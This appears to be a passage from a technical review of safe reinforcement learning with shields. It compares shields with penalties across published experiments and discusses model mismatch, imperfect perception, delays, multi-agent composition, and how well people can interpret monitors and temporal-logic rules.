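*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study that used six simulated tasks in which the agent cannot observe its exact state and rewards are hard to find. The shield tracks the set of states consistent with the agent's observations and actions so far. It allows an action only if, after every possible next observation, some policy can still avoid all bad states and reach the goal with certainty. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

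The rules concern bad states and goals, so an agent with full information could follow them without a record of the past. Here the agent needs its history to work out which states it might be in, and this set of possible states serves the same purpose as a monitor.

The Obstacle task shows how a shield can help. The agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. Without a shield, an agent that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps on average and ends about 95% of its episodes with a large loss, so it needs about 20 episodes, or roughly 240 steps, for each success. With the shield, a random agent cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent gets several times as many successes from the same number of steps, and it learned much faster.

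Penalties can have the opposite effect. In another task, called Avoid, the agent loses 1,000 if a patrolling robot catches it and gains 1,000 at a goal in the far corner. The unshielded agent learned to stay in its own corner, where the patrols could not reach it, and never learned that there was a reward to gain. It received about −100 per episode, while the best possible policy earns 991.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether the shield helps only by giving the agent information. In Obstacle, they gave an unshielded agent its observations, the set of possible states and the list of actions the shield would allow. A shielded agent given only the observations still did far better. The shield restricted that agent to allowed actions, while the unshielded agent had to learn through penalties what the list meant.

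Changing the reward was a weaker substitute for shielding. Agents rewarded for getting closer to the goal learned faster at first, but their final performance could suffer, apparently because unshielded agents took more risks. When agents could observe the full state, the same algorithm quickly found the best policy in every task, even without a shield. So the large benefit of shielding in these tasks depends on how hard they are to learn without a shield.

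The benefit was limited in two tasks. In one of them, Evade, an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield raised a random agent's chance of success from about 1% to 8%, but it improved the trained agent only slightly. It often blocked nothing, and the collisions it prevented were so improbable that unshielded agents rarely suffered them. At an 8% success rate, the agent also had to search for a long time before it received any reward, because a shield removes bad options without leading the agent to good ones.

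The shield reduced performance in Refuel, where a rover has to cross a grid with limited fuel and uncertain movement. The shield makes the rover turn back whenever it might otherwise get too far from a charging station. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, whereas an unshielded one often did by risking an empty tank. The disadvantage disappeared as episodes got longer, because the shielded rover could recharge and try again until its moves happened to go well. With a strict time limit, the rule forbids the most successful strategy, so no learning algorithm could earn as much while obeying it.

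### RECREG against penalties

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with several penalty methods in tabular tasks, where the program stores a separate value for each state and action. They trained each method with ten random seeds and measured results over the last 100 training episodes. The table gives the return, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. The fixed penalty is part of a Q-learning algorithm, and the learned multiplier adjusts the penalty as described earlier.

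| Task and required safety | Fixed penalty | Learned multiplier (PPO) | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming, 0.96 | −22.3; 0.975 | −25.0; 0.990 | −21.7; 0.961 | −22.9; 0.985 |
| bridge over lava, 0.95 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0; 0.959 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.997; 0.998 |
| 81-cell bomb grid, 0.95 | 0.996; 0.996 | 1.000; 0.945 | 0.935; 0.996 | 0.885; 0.993 |
| 225-cell bomb grid, 0.99 | 22.4; 0.947 | 19.1; 0.968 | 26.5; 0.979 | 23.2; 0.996 |
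| Pacman, 0.99 | 0.925; 0.883 | 0.978; 0.891 | 0.912; 0.894 | 0.063; 0.984 |

The 81-cell grid has the rule about staying on a bomb for one more step, and the 225-cell grid has the rule with the 22-state monitor. The other three rules are invariants.

On the smaller bomb grid, the fixed penalty was as safe as RECREG and earned slightly more reward, so a shield offered no advantage by the end of training. On the larger grid, model-based RECREG was the only method in the table to reach a safety level of 0.99, and it earned slightly more than the fixed penalty. An agent without safety measures earned 32.7 on the larger grid but broke the rule in every episode, so reward and safety conflicted.

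On the bridge, an agent without safety measures avoided the lava in only 36.8% of episodes and earned a return of 0.303. The fixed penalty and both versions of RECREG raised safety and return to almost 1. The agent trained with the learned multiplier was safe enough but earned nothing, which suggests that it avoided the lava by never reaching the goal.

Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG met its required safety level in almost all cases. How well this claim holds depends on the requirement for the three rules on the larger grid, which they give as 0.99 in their results but 0.975 in their description of the environment. At 0.99, each learned version of RECREG met the requirement in five of nine tasks. At 0.975, the model-free version met it in eight and the model-based version in six. The fixed penalty met it in four of nine at either level.

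These numbers are weak evidence about safety during exploration because they cover only the end of training. A method that caused thousands of violations early on could still do well in the table. The comparison with recovery methods is also incomplete, because Goodall and Belardinelli describe experiments with Recovery RL but leave it out of their tables of numerical results.

A suitable penalty was hard to find. In a separate test on the larger grid, adding an automatically computed form of reward shaping to the fixed-penalty method made the agent settle on the safest possible policy, which earned nothing. A different form of shaping, which encouraged the agent to return the monitor quickly to its starting state, improved both safety and reward. The first form also made RECREG less stable and its final policy worse, but did not make it collapse.

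### What an accurate model is worth

The shield's performance in Pacman depended heavily on its model. With a learned model, RECREG kept the agent away from the ghost in 98.4% of episodes, but the agent collected its one piece of food in only about 6%. With exact transition probabilities, the same method reached a safety level of 0.997 and a return of 0.995. Blocking dangerous actions therefore barely reduces the return in this task if the shield can identify them accurately. The learned model had more than 8,000 states and needed many visits to become reliable, which made the shield far too cautious.

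Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact version with ProbShield, the method that makes the agent divide a risk budget among possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG, exact | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −26.0; 0.990 |
| bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.933; 0.978 |
| 225-cell bomb grid, 22-state monitor | 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 19.0; 0.985 |
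| Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.966; 0.993 |

RECREG earned more in every task. Media streaming was the only task where the measured safety of exact RECREG was below the requirement, at 0.951 instead of 0.96. The shortfall equals one standard error, so it may be due to chance. It could also be related to the gap in RECREG's safety theorem described earlier, which leaves the backup policy's own risk out of the total. Because this task has negative rewards, the proof of optimal return does not apply to it, but the safety theorem is still meant to hold, since it covers any task policy.

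Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to the additional choice of budgets, but two other differences in the set-up could also explain them. RECREG used tabular Q-learning, while ProbShield used a neural network and a different algorithm. The listed settings also give ProbShield an epsilon of 0.01. If that value applied to all four tasks, ProbShield could use only a quarter of the risk permitted in media streaming and a fifth of that permitted on the bridge. Its safety level of exactly 0.990 in media streaming would be consistent with this. The table therefore supports RECREG as a simpler method that can learn well, but it does not isolate the effect of budgets.

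### Larger tasks with learned predictions

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a program that learns to predict the game and trains its policy on the predicted sequences. They tested the five-state monitor for surfacing, oxygen and enemies separately from the 31-state monitor for the 30-step deadline. The table shows average scores over five seeds, followed by violation rates in units of 0.0001.

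| Method | 5-state monitor | 31-state monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without safety measures | 2,440; 5.3 | 2,440; 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a learned penalty | 706; 9.8 | 580; 1.9 |
| an earlier shield with a learned model | 2,350; 4.2 | 2,480; 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140; 4.4 | 2,700; 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest average scores, though its lead over the unprotected agent is uncertain because the standard errors are between 326 and 400 points. The learned penalty clearly eliminated most of the score, but under the deadline it produced slightly fewer violations than either shield. The five-state rule largely describes good play, so even the unprotected agent rarely broke it. The deadline result is better evidence that a shield can enforce a long rule with little loss of score, since RECREG reduced the violation rate by about 86% without lowering the score.

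RECREG had no proven limit on violations in this experiment. Its risk estimates came from a neural network, and the threshold was 0.01 at every step. Over a game that can last 27,000 steps, these thresholds add up to far more than 1, so their sum gives no useful limit on the probability of a violation.

The results favour penalties more in Safety Gym, where the agents had to avoid hazards using only camera images. With the point robot, the average return fell from 22.2 without protection to 17.3 with RECREG at the easier level, and from 20.6 to 7.9 at the harder level. With the car, it fell from 17.4 to 7.6. A learned penalty gave higher returns than RECREG (19.1, 12.7 and 11.2) but also higher violation rates in all three tasks. With the car, its violation rate was 0.044, against 0.0037 for RECREG. A designer who can tolerate occasional contact would have reason to prefer the penalty.

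### Removing the shield after training

If a shield reduces reward, designers might use it to guide early learning and then remove it, especially if it is more cautious than the task requires. Carr and colleagues add that an agent without a shield can be easier to analyse formally.

The experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the policy after complete episodes. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In two of the four versions, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. One version then switched it off at once, while the other gradually lowered its probability of intervening from 1 to 0. Each episode can contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six tasks.

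| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations after the sudden change must have occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, so the agent broke the rule in about 47% of them. It had learned little under early protection about which actions to avoid. This is expected with a pre-shield, because an agent that can never choose an action gets no information about its effects. The agent had learned some good routes, however, and after training it broke the rule about half as often as an agent that never had a shield.

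Gradual removal, which combines blocking with penalties, worked much better. When the shield did not intervene, the agent could take a dangerous action and receive the penalty, but most of its experience still came from successful episodes. The count during learning was low partly because the shield still intervened some of the time. The count of five after learning is better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid danger by itself.

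Violations still occurred, and the policy has no safety guarantee once the shield is gone. The tasks were also small simulations in which the agent could practise without protection. Gradual removal is therefore suitable if a violation is tolerable. If a single violation would be a disaster, the designer has to keep the shield or prove by other means that the finished policy is safe.

### Which method suits which task

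How much a shield helps depends largely on how long the agent trains. The shield helps learning only temporarily, because an unshielded agent can also learn to avoid danger given enough time. If the shield excludes the best acceptable policy, however, the loss of reward is permanent. Blocking is therefore easiest to justify when rewards are rare, crashes cut attempts short and experience is hard to collect. Designers can check part of this before training by letting an agent act at random with and without the shield and counting how often it reaches a reward. In Obstacle, the two counts would differ greatly.

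Penalties are the better choice for learning if violations in a simulator do no harm, the agent can train for a long time, and the only available shield is crude. They also suit designers who want the agent to weigh rare contact against additional reward. But the agent has to find the reward despite the penalties, which it failed to do in Avoid, and the designer has to accept every violation during training.

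If violations during training are unacceptable, a higher final return does not justify using penalties instead of a shield. The designer then has to reduce the return lost to shielding by improving the shield's model, lengthening the episodes or relaxing a rule that is stricter than necessary.

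## Whether the guarantee holds outside the model

In the safety game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins as soon as the environment does something that its abstract model excludes. Without this convention, the environment player could fill the water tank in a single second, and no shield would exist. But the convention also means that the guarantee no longer holds once the real environment departs from the model.

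### A tank that fills too fast

The abstraction of the water tank assumes that at most 2 litres flow in per second, so the shield lets the agent open the valve at any level up to 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. If the real pipe delivers 3 litres per second and nobody uses any water, opening the valve at 93 litres raises the level to 102 litres.

| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Real level |
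|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 102: overflow |

The reading of 96 after the first second is impossible in the model, so the abstraction enters its mismatch state. The agent has now won the game, and every further action keeps it in a winning state. A shield that follows the construction literally therefore allows every action from then on. It even stops enforcing the three-second rule for the valve, which is unrelated to the inflow. Closing the valve at 96 litres would break that rule but prevent the overflow, and the shield allows the agent to do this without requiring it.

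Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a mismatch during operation proves the abstraction wrong. A designer could use the mismatch to trigger an alarm or an emergency procedure, though the warning may come too late. Suppose people draw 1 litre per second during the first two seconds. The level rises from 93 to 95 and then to 97, as the model allows. If they then turn off the taps, the level reaches 100 in the third second, and the mismatch and the overflow occur at the same step.

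If the designer had allowed for 3 litres per second from the start, the shield would have blocked opening the valve above 90 litres. In the whole-litre version of the game, this safety margin would increase the number of safe states lost from nine to 12, out of 594. That is a small loss, but the designer has to know which assumption needs a margin.

Shields based on probabilities usually fail more gradually. If an attempt to leave bomb b fails with probability 0.05 instead of the modelled 0.025, the risk of staying for a second step is 0.045 instead of 0.0225. A shield with a threshold of 0.03 would allow this action when it should block it, but it would still block much riskier ones.

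### Labels from a camera

A monitor also needs correct labels. In the bomb grid, the label follows from the robot's known position, but a real robot might rely on a neural network to recognise hazards in camera images. Suppose the network misses a bomb in 5% of images, independently, and the agent always proposes Stay. The shield blocks a third step only if the monitor has counted the first two. A miss on either of those steps resets the counter to 0, so the shield fails on 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of visits. Under other rules, a missed label can have a longer effect. If the network misses the moment when the submarine picks up a diver, the 30-step deadline never starts, and the monitor never registers the violation.

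In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) adapt a shield designed for perfect perception. Their perception network returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled images to calibrate these sets so that they contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The new shield allows an action only if the original shield would allow it in every state in the set.

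Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield in a simulation of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 simulated camera images and divided the safe positions and headings into 15 states. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets of possible states larger. The robot was then less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck, meaning that no action was safe in every state in the set. It completed more runs at 95% than with a shield that relied on the network's single estimate of the state, but fewer at the higher levels because it got stuck so often. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could take another image, stop or alert a human operator, but they did not test these responses.

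The 95% guarantee holds only if the images in operation resemble those used for calibration. A shield can undermine this condition because it changes which states the agent visits, and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work. They prove a limit on the risk of a whole run, but the proof assumes perfect perception and an agent that never gets stuck. Even then, if each allowed action carries a risk of at most 0.1, the proof only guarantees that the risk over 30 steps is at most 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

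*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates how often the network makes each error in each true state. These error rates stay the same if the shield changes where the agent goes. The shield combines them with a known model of movement and all past observations to calculate how likely each state is. Because the error rates are estimated from limited data, they are given as ranges, and so are the state probabilities. The shield allows an action if the probability that it is safe reaches a threshold even in the worst case.

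In their worked example there are two states, and the first has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An observation then arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The lowest possible new probability of the first state is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state, the shield allows it at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

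Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulated episodes for each setting. The table shows results for the taxiing task and for a grid with 50 states but only three different observations. For each shield, they chose the threshold with the fewest failures. The last column is the remainder.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxiing | current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
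| taxiing | history, error rates treated as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| taxiing | history, worst case over ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| grid | history, error rates treated as exact | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| grid | history, worst case over ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Planning for the worst case reduced failures in both tasks, but about a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed. That figure may be too low, because it comes from the best of nine thresholds. The same shield failed in 34% of runs at a threshold of 0.95, which is stricter and should be safer. In a separate comparison on the taxiing task, the older conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%.

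The formal guarantee is also weak over long runs. With a threshold of 0.95 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Raising it to 0.99 would require a threshold of about 0.9995, which would probably leave the agent stuck most of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions such as fog push the network's error rates outside the estimated ranges.

The worst-case calculation was two to five orders of magnitude slower than the simpler methods. It was practical with 16 and 50 states but not with 82. All these rules are invariants, and a rule with memory would make the problem harder because the shield would also be uncertain about the monitor's state. Even the small bomb grid has up to 324 product states, far more than this method could handle. Scarbro and Mangal offer a faster version that checks only a sample of the possible probabilities, but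 it lacks the guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) instead uses a probabilistic logic program to turn the agent's policy into a safer one based on noisy sensor readings.

### Observations that arrive late

Even a correct label can be out of date. Suppose each reading of the water tank's level is one second old. If the valve is open, the level could have risen by 2 litres since the reading, so the agent may leave an unlocked valve open only up to a reading of 95 instead of 97. The limit of 93 for opening the valve does not change, because the shield records that the valve has been closed, so the level cannot have risen.

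*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) generalises this calculation. The shield remembers the last state it received and every action since then, and it allows an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation whatever the environment has done in the meantime. To compute the shield, a program first solves the game without delay. It then removes the states that are lost with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so each round makes the next problem smaller. In the worst case, the computing time still grows exponentially with the delay.

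The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driver program modified to drive more recklessly. In one scenario, the car meets another car at a junction, and in the other, it approaches pedestrians at a crossing. Each step lasts half a second. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay, while the junction shield took 167 seconds with a three-step delay. With longer delays, the shields made the car brake earlier. There were no collisions in any of the junction scenarios tested, and no violations of the pedestrian rule.

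The pedestrian test also shows how a model can fail despite a safety margin. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. Even so, the game occasionally reached states with no winning action, because the model rounds positions and speeds. If the model were correct, a shielded run that starts in the winning region could never reach such a state, so the proof did not cover these runs, although the rule held in them.

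A grid experiment measured how much delay reduces performance. A robot collects treasures while a child chases it at random, and the robot must never collide with the child. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

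With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures, because the shield kept it further from the child's last known position. These shields replaced a blocked action with one that kept the robot as many steps as possible from a collision. Shields that instead chose actions that would remain safe under longer delays gave almost the same results. The designer also has to know the maximum delay, since the guarantee does not cover messages that arrive later.

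### Several agents at once

When several agents share an environment, a single shield for all of them has to consider every combination of their states. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) demonstrates this with a line of cars that must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres. The environment controls the front car, and a learning agent controls each of the others. With only three cars, the program had completed less than 3% of the computation for a common shield after 12 hours.

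Each car has a separately computed shield, whose only inputs are the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Without an assumption about the car behind, no such shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind could crash into it and bring it to a halt, and it could then no longer keep its distance from the car in front. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. That shield guarantees that the last car never hits the car in front of it, so the next shield can be computed on the assumption that its car won't be hit from behind. The same reasoning applies to each car up the line.

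This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, makes the computation much faster. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, computing the common shield for three cars took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full 200 metres, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and used copies of it in a line of ten cars. The cars do not need to communicate while driving. They observed no violations when they tested the trained agents.

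Separate shields can forbid actions that would be safe if the agents coordinated, so in theory a common shield allows better policies. The designer also has to find guarantees for each agent by hand and order the agents so that each relies only on those earlier in the order. For example, when two cars meet at a junction, one must be able to avoid a collision whatever the other does, because they cannot both assume that the other will give way. Every car in the line also depends on the shields behind it. If one of those shields is faulty, the car in front of it loses its guarantee even if that car's own shield is correct.

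*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically searches for combinations of local rules that together imply the common rule. The agents then learn which of these certified combinations gives the highest return. *VACS* (2026) applies assume-guarantee shields to agents that exchange messages. Each shield assumes that the other agents' messages meet declared conditions. The guarantee covers only agents that act in synchronised rounds.

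### Hazards missing from the rule

Even with a perfect model and perfect labels, a shield prevents only what its specification forbids. Alshiekh and colleagues' specification for the hot-water tank covers the water level and the valve but not the temperature. If the heater made the water dangerously hot, their proof of correctness would still hold. An excessive inflow would eventually cause a mismatch with the abstraction, but overheating would not, because the abstraction does not include temperature.

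The pedestrian rule in the driving simulator has a similar gap. It counts a state as unsafe only if the car is moving faster than 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is closer to the crossing than the car. The car could therefore hit a pedestrian at 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres per hour, without violating the rule, so a run with no violations may still include collisions. The designers may have chosen the speed limit to let the car creep forward near people, but the proof cannot establish whether that choice is acceptable.

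A shield can also omit constraints deliberately. In *VACS*, each safety constraint belongs to a value, and an agent's shield leaves out the constraints for values the agent gives little weight. This avoids unnecessary restrictions, but setting a weight too low can remove protection against a real hazard.

No synthesis algorithm can fill such gaps, because the rule is one of its inputs. People have to identify the missing hazard, add a fact to the labels and extend the rule. Each addition can enlarge the monitor and the model and leave the agent with fewer allowed actions. The sensors also have to detect the new fact reliably, or the new labels may be wrong.

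### From theory to use

Pranger and Könighofer name two main barriers to using shields in reinforcement learning. The first is that Tempest, the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments, runs from the command line and produces a lookup table instead of working within Python. The second is that users have to describe the environment in PRISM, a specialised modelling language that few reinforcement learning researchers know, and decide which details matter for safety.

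Their Python library, TempestPy, largely removes the first barrier. The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety property such as "unsafe within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. Before training, TempestPy calculates once the lowest achievable probability of violating the property after each action. It then blocks actions whose probability is above the threshold. If every action is above it, TempestPy allows only the least risky ones.

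The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The shield's proof does not cover this function, so a mistake in it has the same effect as a wrong label. The threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not limit the total risk of a run, as the three-state example showed.

For the second barrier, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid environments with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The software generates the PRISM model from the same definition as the environment. They compared shielded and unshielded agents in two of these grids, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent must cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into the lava, while unshielded agents kept slipping into it throughout training.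 In the second, where an opponent patrols, only the shielded agent learned to reach the goal reliably without being caught.

These experiments show that the software works and that a shield can speed up learning, but they do not test what happens when the model is wrong, because the model matches the environment by construction. They also measure rewards and violations but not the time needed to compute or run the shield. TempestPy currently lists every state individually, which restricts it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for other software, including the robot simulator Isaac Lab.

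The taxiing, driving and car-following experiments also took place in simulation. Yüksel and colleagues note that safety and operational constraints still limit the use of reinforcement learning on real systems. The robot-arm trial described earlier used real hardware but no shield computed from a model, so it does not show how such a shield performs when the model is wrong.

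## Whether people can understand a monitor and its interventions

To find a gap in a rule, such as the missing temperature limit for the water tank, someone has to read the rule and notice what it permits. Researchers who use temporal logic and automata often claim that these make a system interpretable, meaning that people can tell what it will do and why. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about formal specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

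The claim covers four different questions, and a monitor answers some of them better than others.

| What a person might ask | What the monitor provides |
|---|---|
| What does the rule require? | an exact statement, for those who can read it |
| How close is the robot to a violation? | the current monitor state |
| Why did the shield block this action? | a complete answer only if the action would break the rule at once |
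| Why does the agent behave as it does? | nothing |

The bomb monitor is the best case for the first three. If the counter is at 2 and the shield blocks Stay, it is enough to say, "The robot has been on a bomb for two steps, and the rule forbids a third." Both halves come directly from the monitor, and anyone can check them against the last two labels.

A large monitor can be as easy to understand as a small one. For the 30-step deadline in Seaquest, a display only needs to show how many steps are left. If the monitor is derived from a formula, the display can also show what the formula still requires, such as "the very next step must be clear". But for the rule that requires a signal exactly ten steps after each visit to a bomb, each monitor state records ten separate yes-or-no facts, and no single number can summarise them.

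The agent's policy remains opaque in every case. When the counter is at 1, the robot may stay or leave, and the monitor does not show why it chose one or the other. If designers use penalties instead of a shield, there are no blocked actions to explain, and whatever leads the agent to avoid a bomb is hidden in its learned estimates.

### When the reason is a possible future

Suppose the water tank contains 95 litres and the valve is closed and unlocked. Opening the valve would not break a rule immediately, but the shield blocks it because the resulting state is not among the 585 states of the winning region. That fact alone would not satisfy an operator. A useful explanation needs a counterexample, a possible run that ends in a violation. Here, if nobody uses any water, the level rises to 97, 99 and then 101 litres before the agent may close the valve again.

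One run is enough here because the locked valve leaves the agent no choice. When the agent has a choice, the explanation has to show that every response could fail. For the move to the centre of the three-by-three bomb block, that means five continuations, one per action. The number grows quickly with the number of decisions left before the violation. With five actions and six decisions, there could be 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of actions to rule out.

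*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) generates explanations for shields that allow an action if its risk is at most epsilon. It classifies a state as safe if every action meets this threshold, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none do but the agent has not yet broken the rule. A state is unsafe if the agent has already broken the rule.

The user can then ask for more detail in three stages. In the example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed.

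1. A decision tree, which classifies a state through a series of yes-or-no questions, places the car in a critical state because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. Another decision tree gives the allowed actions. Only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. A tree of possible runs shows the consequences of the blocked action. Keeping the speed would take the car to position 5, from which even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

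To build the third tree, the program assumes that the agent takes the blocked action and then always chooses the least risky action. It lists the most probable runs that end in a violation until their combined probability exceeds epsilon. This justifies the block, because any other behaviour after the blocked action would be at least as risky. For instance, on a slippery grid with holes and an epsilon of 0.075, the tree for a blocked move north contains runs with a combined probability of 0.08.

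The length of such an explanation depends on how the risk is distributed. If epsilon is 0, one possible violation is enough. If epsilon is 0.075 and no single run has a probability above 0.001, the tree needs at least 76 runs, and few people would read them all.

The method also assumes that the allowed actions depend only on the current state. But the offline shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* may block an action because of another risky choice earlier in the log of the agent's behaviour, and a tree of future runs cannot show that reason.

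### Replacing lookup tables with decision trees

Software usually stores a shield as a lookup table that lists the allowed actions for every state. Rieder and colleagues replace it with decision trees that reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. They tested the trees on the slippery grids, a simulated highway and an aircraft taxiing task. The table shows the sizes for the last two tasks, with trees measured in nodes. Each task has several trees of allowed actions, so the last column is an average.

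| Task | Entries in the lookup table | One tree for the whole shield | Tree of risk categories | Tree of allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
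| taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the lookup table with a tree. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, a single tree is already about 400 times smaller than the table. Splitting it gives two trees with about 102 nodes in total. But in three of the six tasks, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single one, so splitting helps only with complicated shields. A person can understand one decision by following one path through each tree, but would need all the trees of allowed actions to check the whole shield.

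Trees can also compress shields for continuous environments. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into a grid of cells and computes the allowed actions for each. It then merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger rectangular regions, without changing what the shield allows. For a ball that a player must keep bouncing, this reduces 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions, though half of the original cells represent a ball that has already stopped and are easy to merge. A small water-tank model shrinks from 168 cells to 24 regions.

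This compression is mainly meant to fit shields onto small embedded devices, and a person still could not easily read 2,972 regions. The regions show which actions the shield allows, but not why. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that explaining why a state counts as unsafe would help designers find errors in their models, but they leave this to future work.

The size of a tree depends heavily on the quantities it uses. In an earlier study of the bouncing ball, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) obtained a tree of 940 nodes from the ball's height and velocity. When they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant in free flight, a similar shield needed only 49 nodes. Anyone who knows some physics can understand the smaller tree's questions about energy.

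A smaller tree is not always easier to understand, though. In the same study, a cart had to keep a pole upright, and a change of variables reduced the tree from 99 nodes to 32. The new variable was the difference between the pole's angular velocity and −141.6953·θ³ − 4.5508·θ, where θ is the pole's angle. The researchers had fitted this formula to the boundaries of a rough shield. The smaller tree has fewer tests, but an operator could hardly work them out without a computer.

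The number of nodes in a shield's decision tree does not show whether people understand the shield. *SOS* (2019) produced small decision trees for safe strategies and described them as more readable, but left it to future work to examine this claim in detail. Rieder and colleagues, who believe their framework is the first to combine explanations with formal safety guarantees in reinforcement learning, measure explainability by tree size and also leave a user study for later. Neither paper tested its trees on users, so they provide no evidence that the trees help people predict when a shield will block an action or notice when it blocks one wrongly.

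### How well people read temporal logic

Researchers have tested whether people understand the rules themselves, with discouraging results. Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases and chose among three answers for each: the specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), no plan could satisfy it, or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

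On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards answering "valid". They usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. For a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous error because the approved rule permits harm.

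The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Showing a shield as a decision tree may therefore not make it easier to understand, although the trees in this study represented specifications rather than the actions a shield allows. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but these 13 participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

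The task was harder than understanding the bomb rule because participants had to consider every possible plan and check for liveness as well as safety, in a game that was new to them. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to checking real robots. The results are strong evidence against relying on people to approve a specification by reading it, but they provide little evidence of how well people understand the explanation of a single blocked action.

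Even trained people make mistakes with single formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker introducing LTL at a research colloquium made a mistake and nobody in the audience pointed it out, though some of them knew the logic. They first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students in a logic course, then tested three further groups. The table shows the share of incorrect answers.

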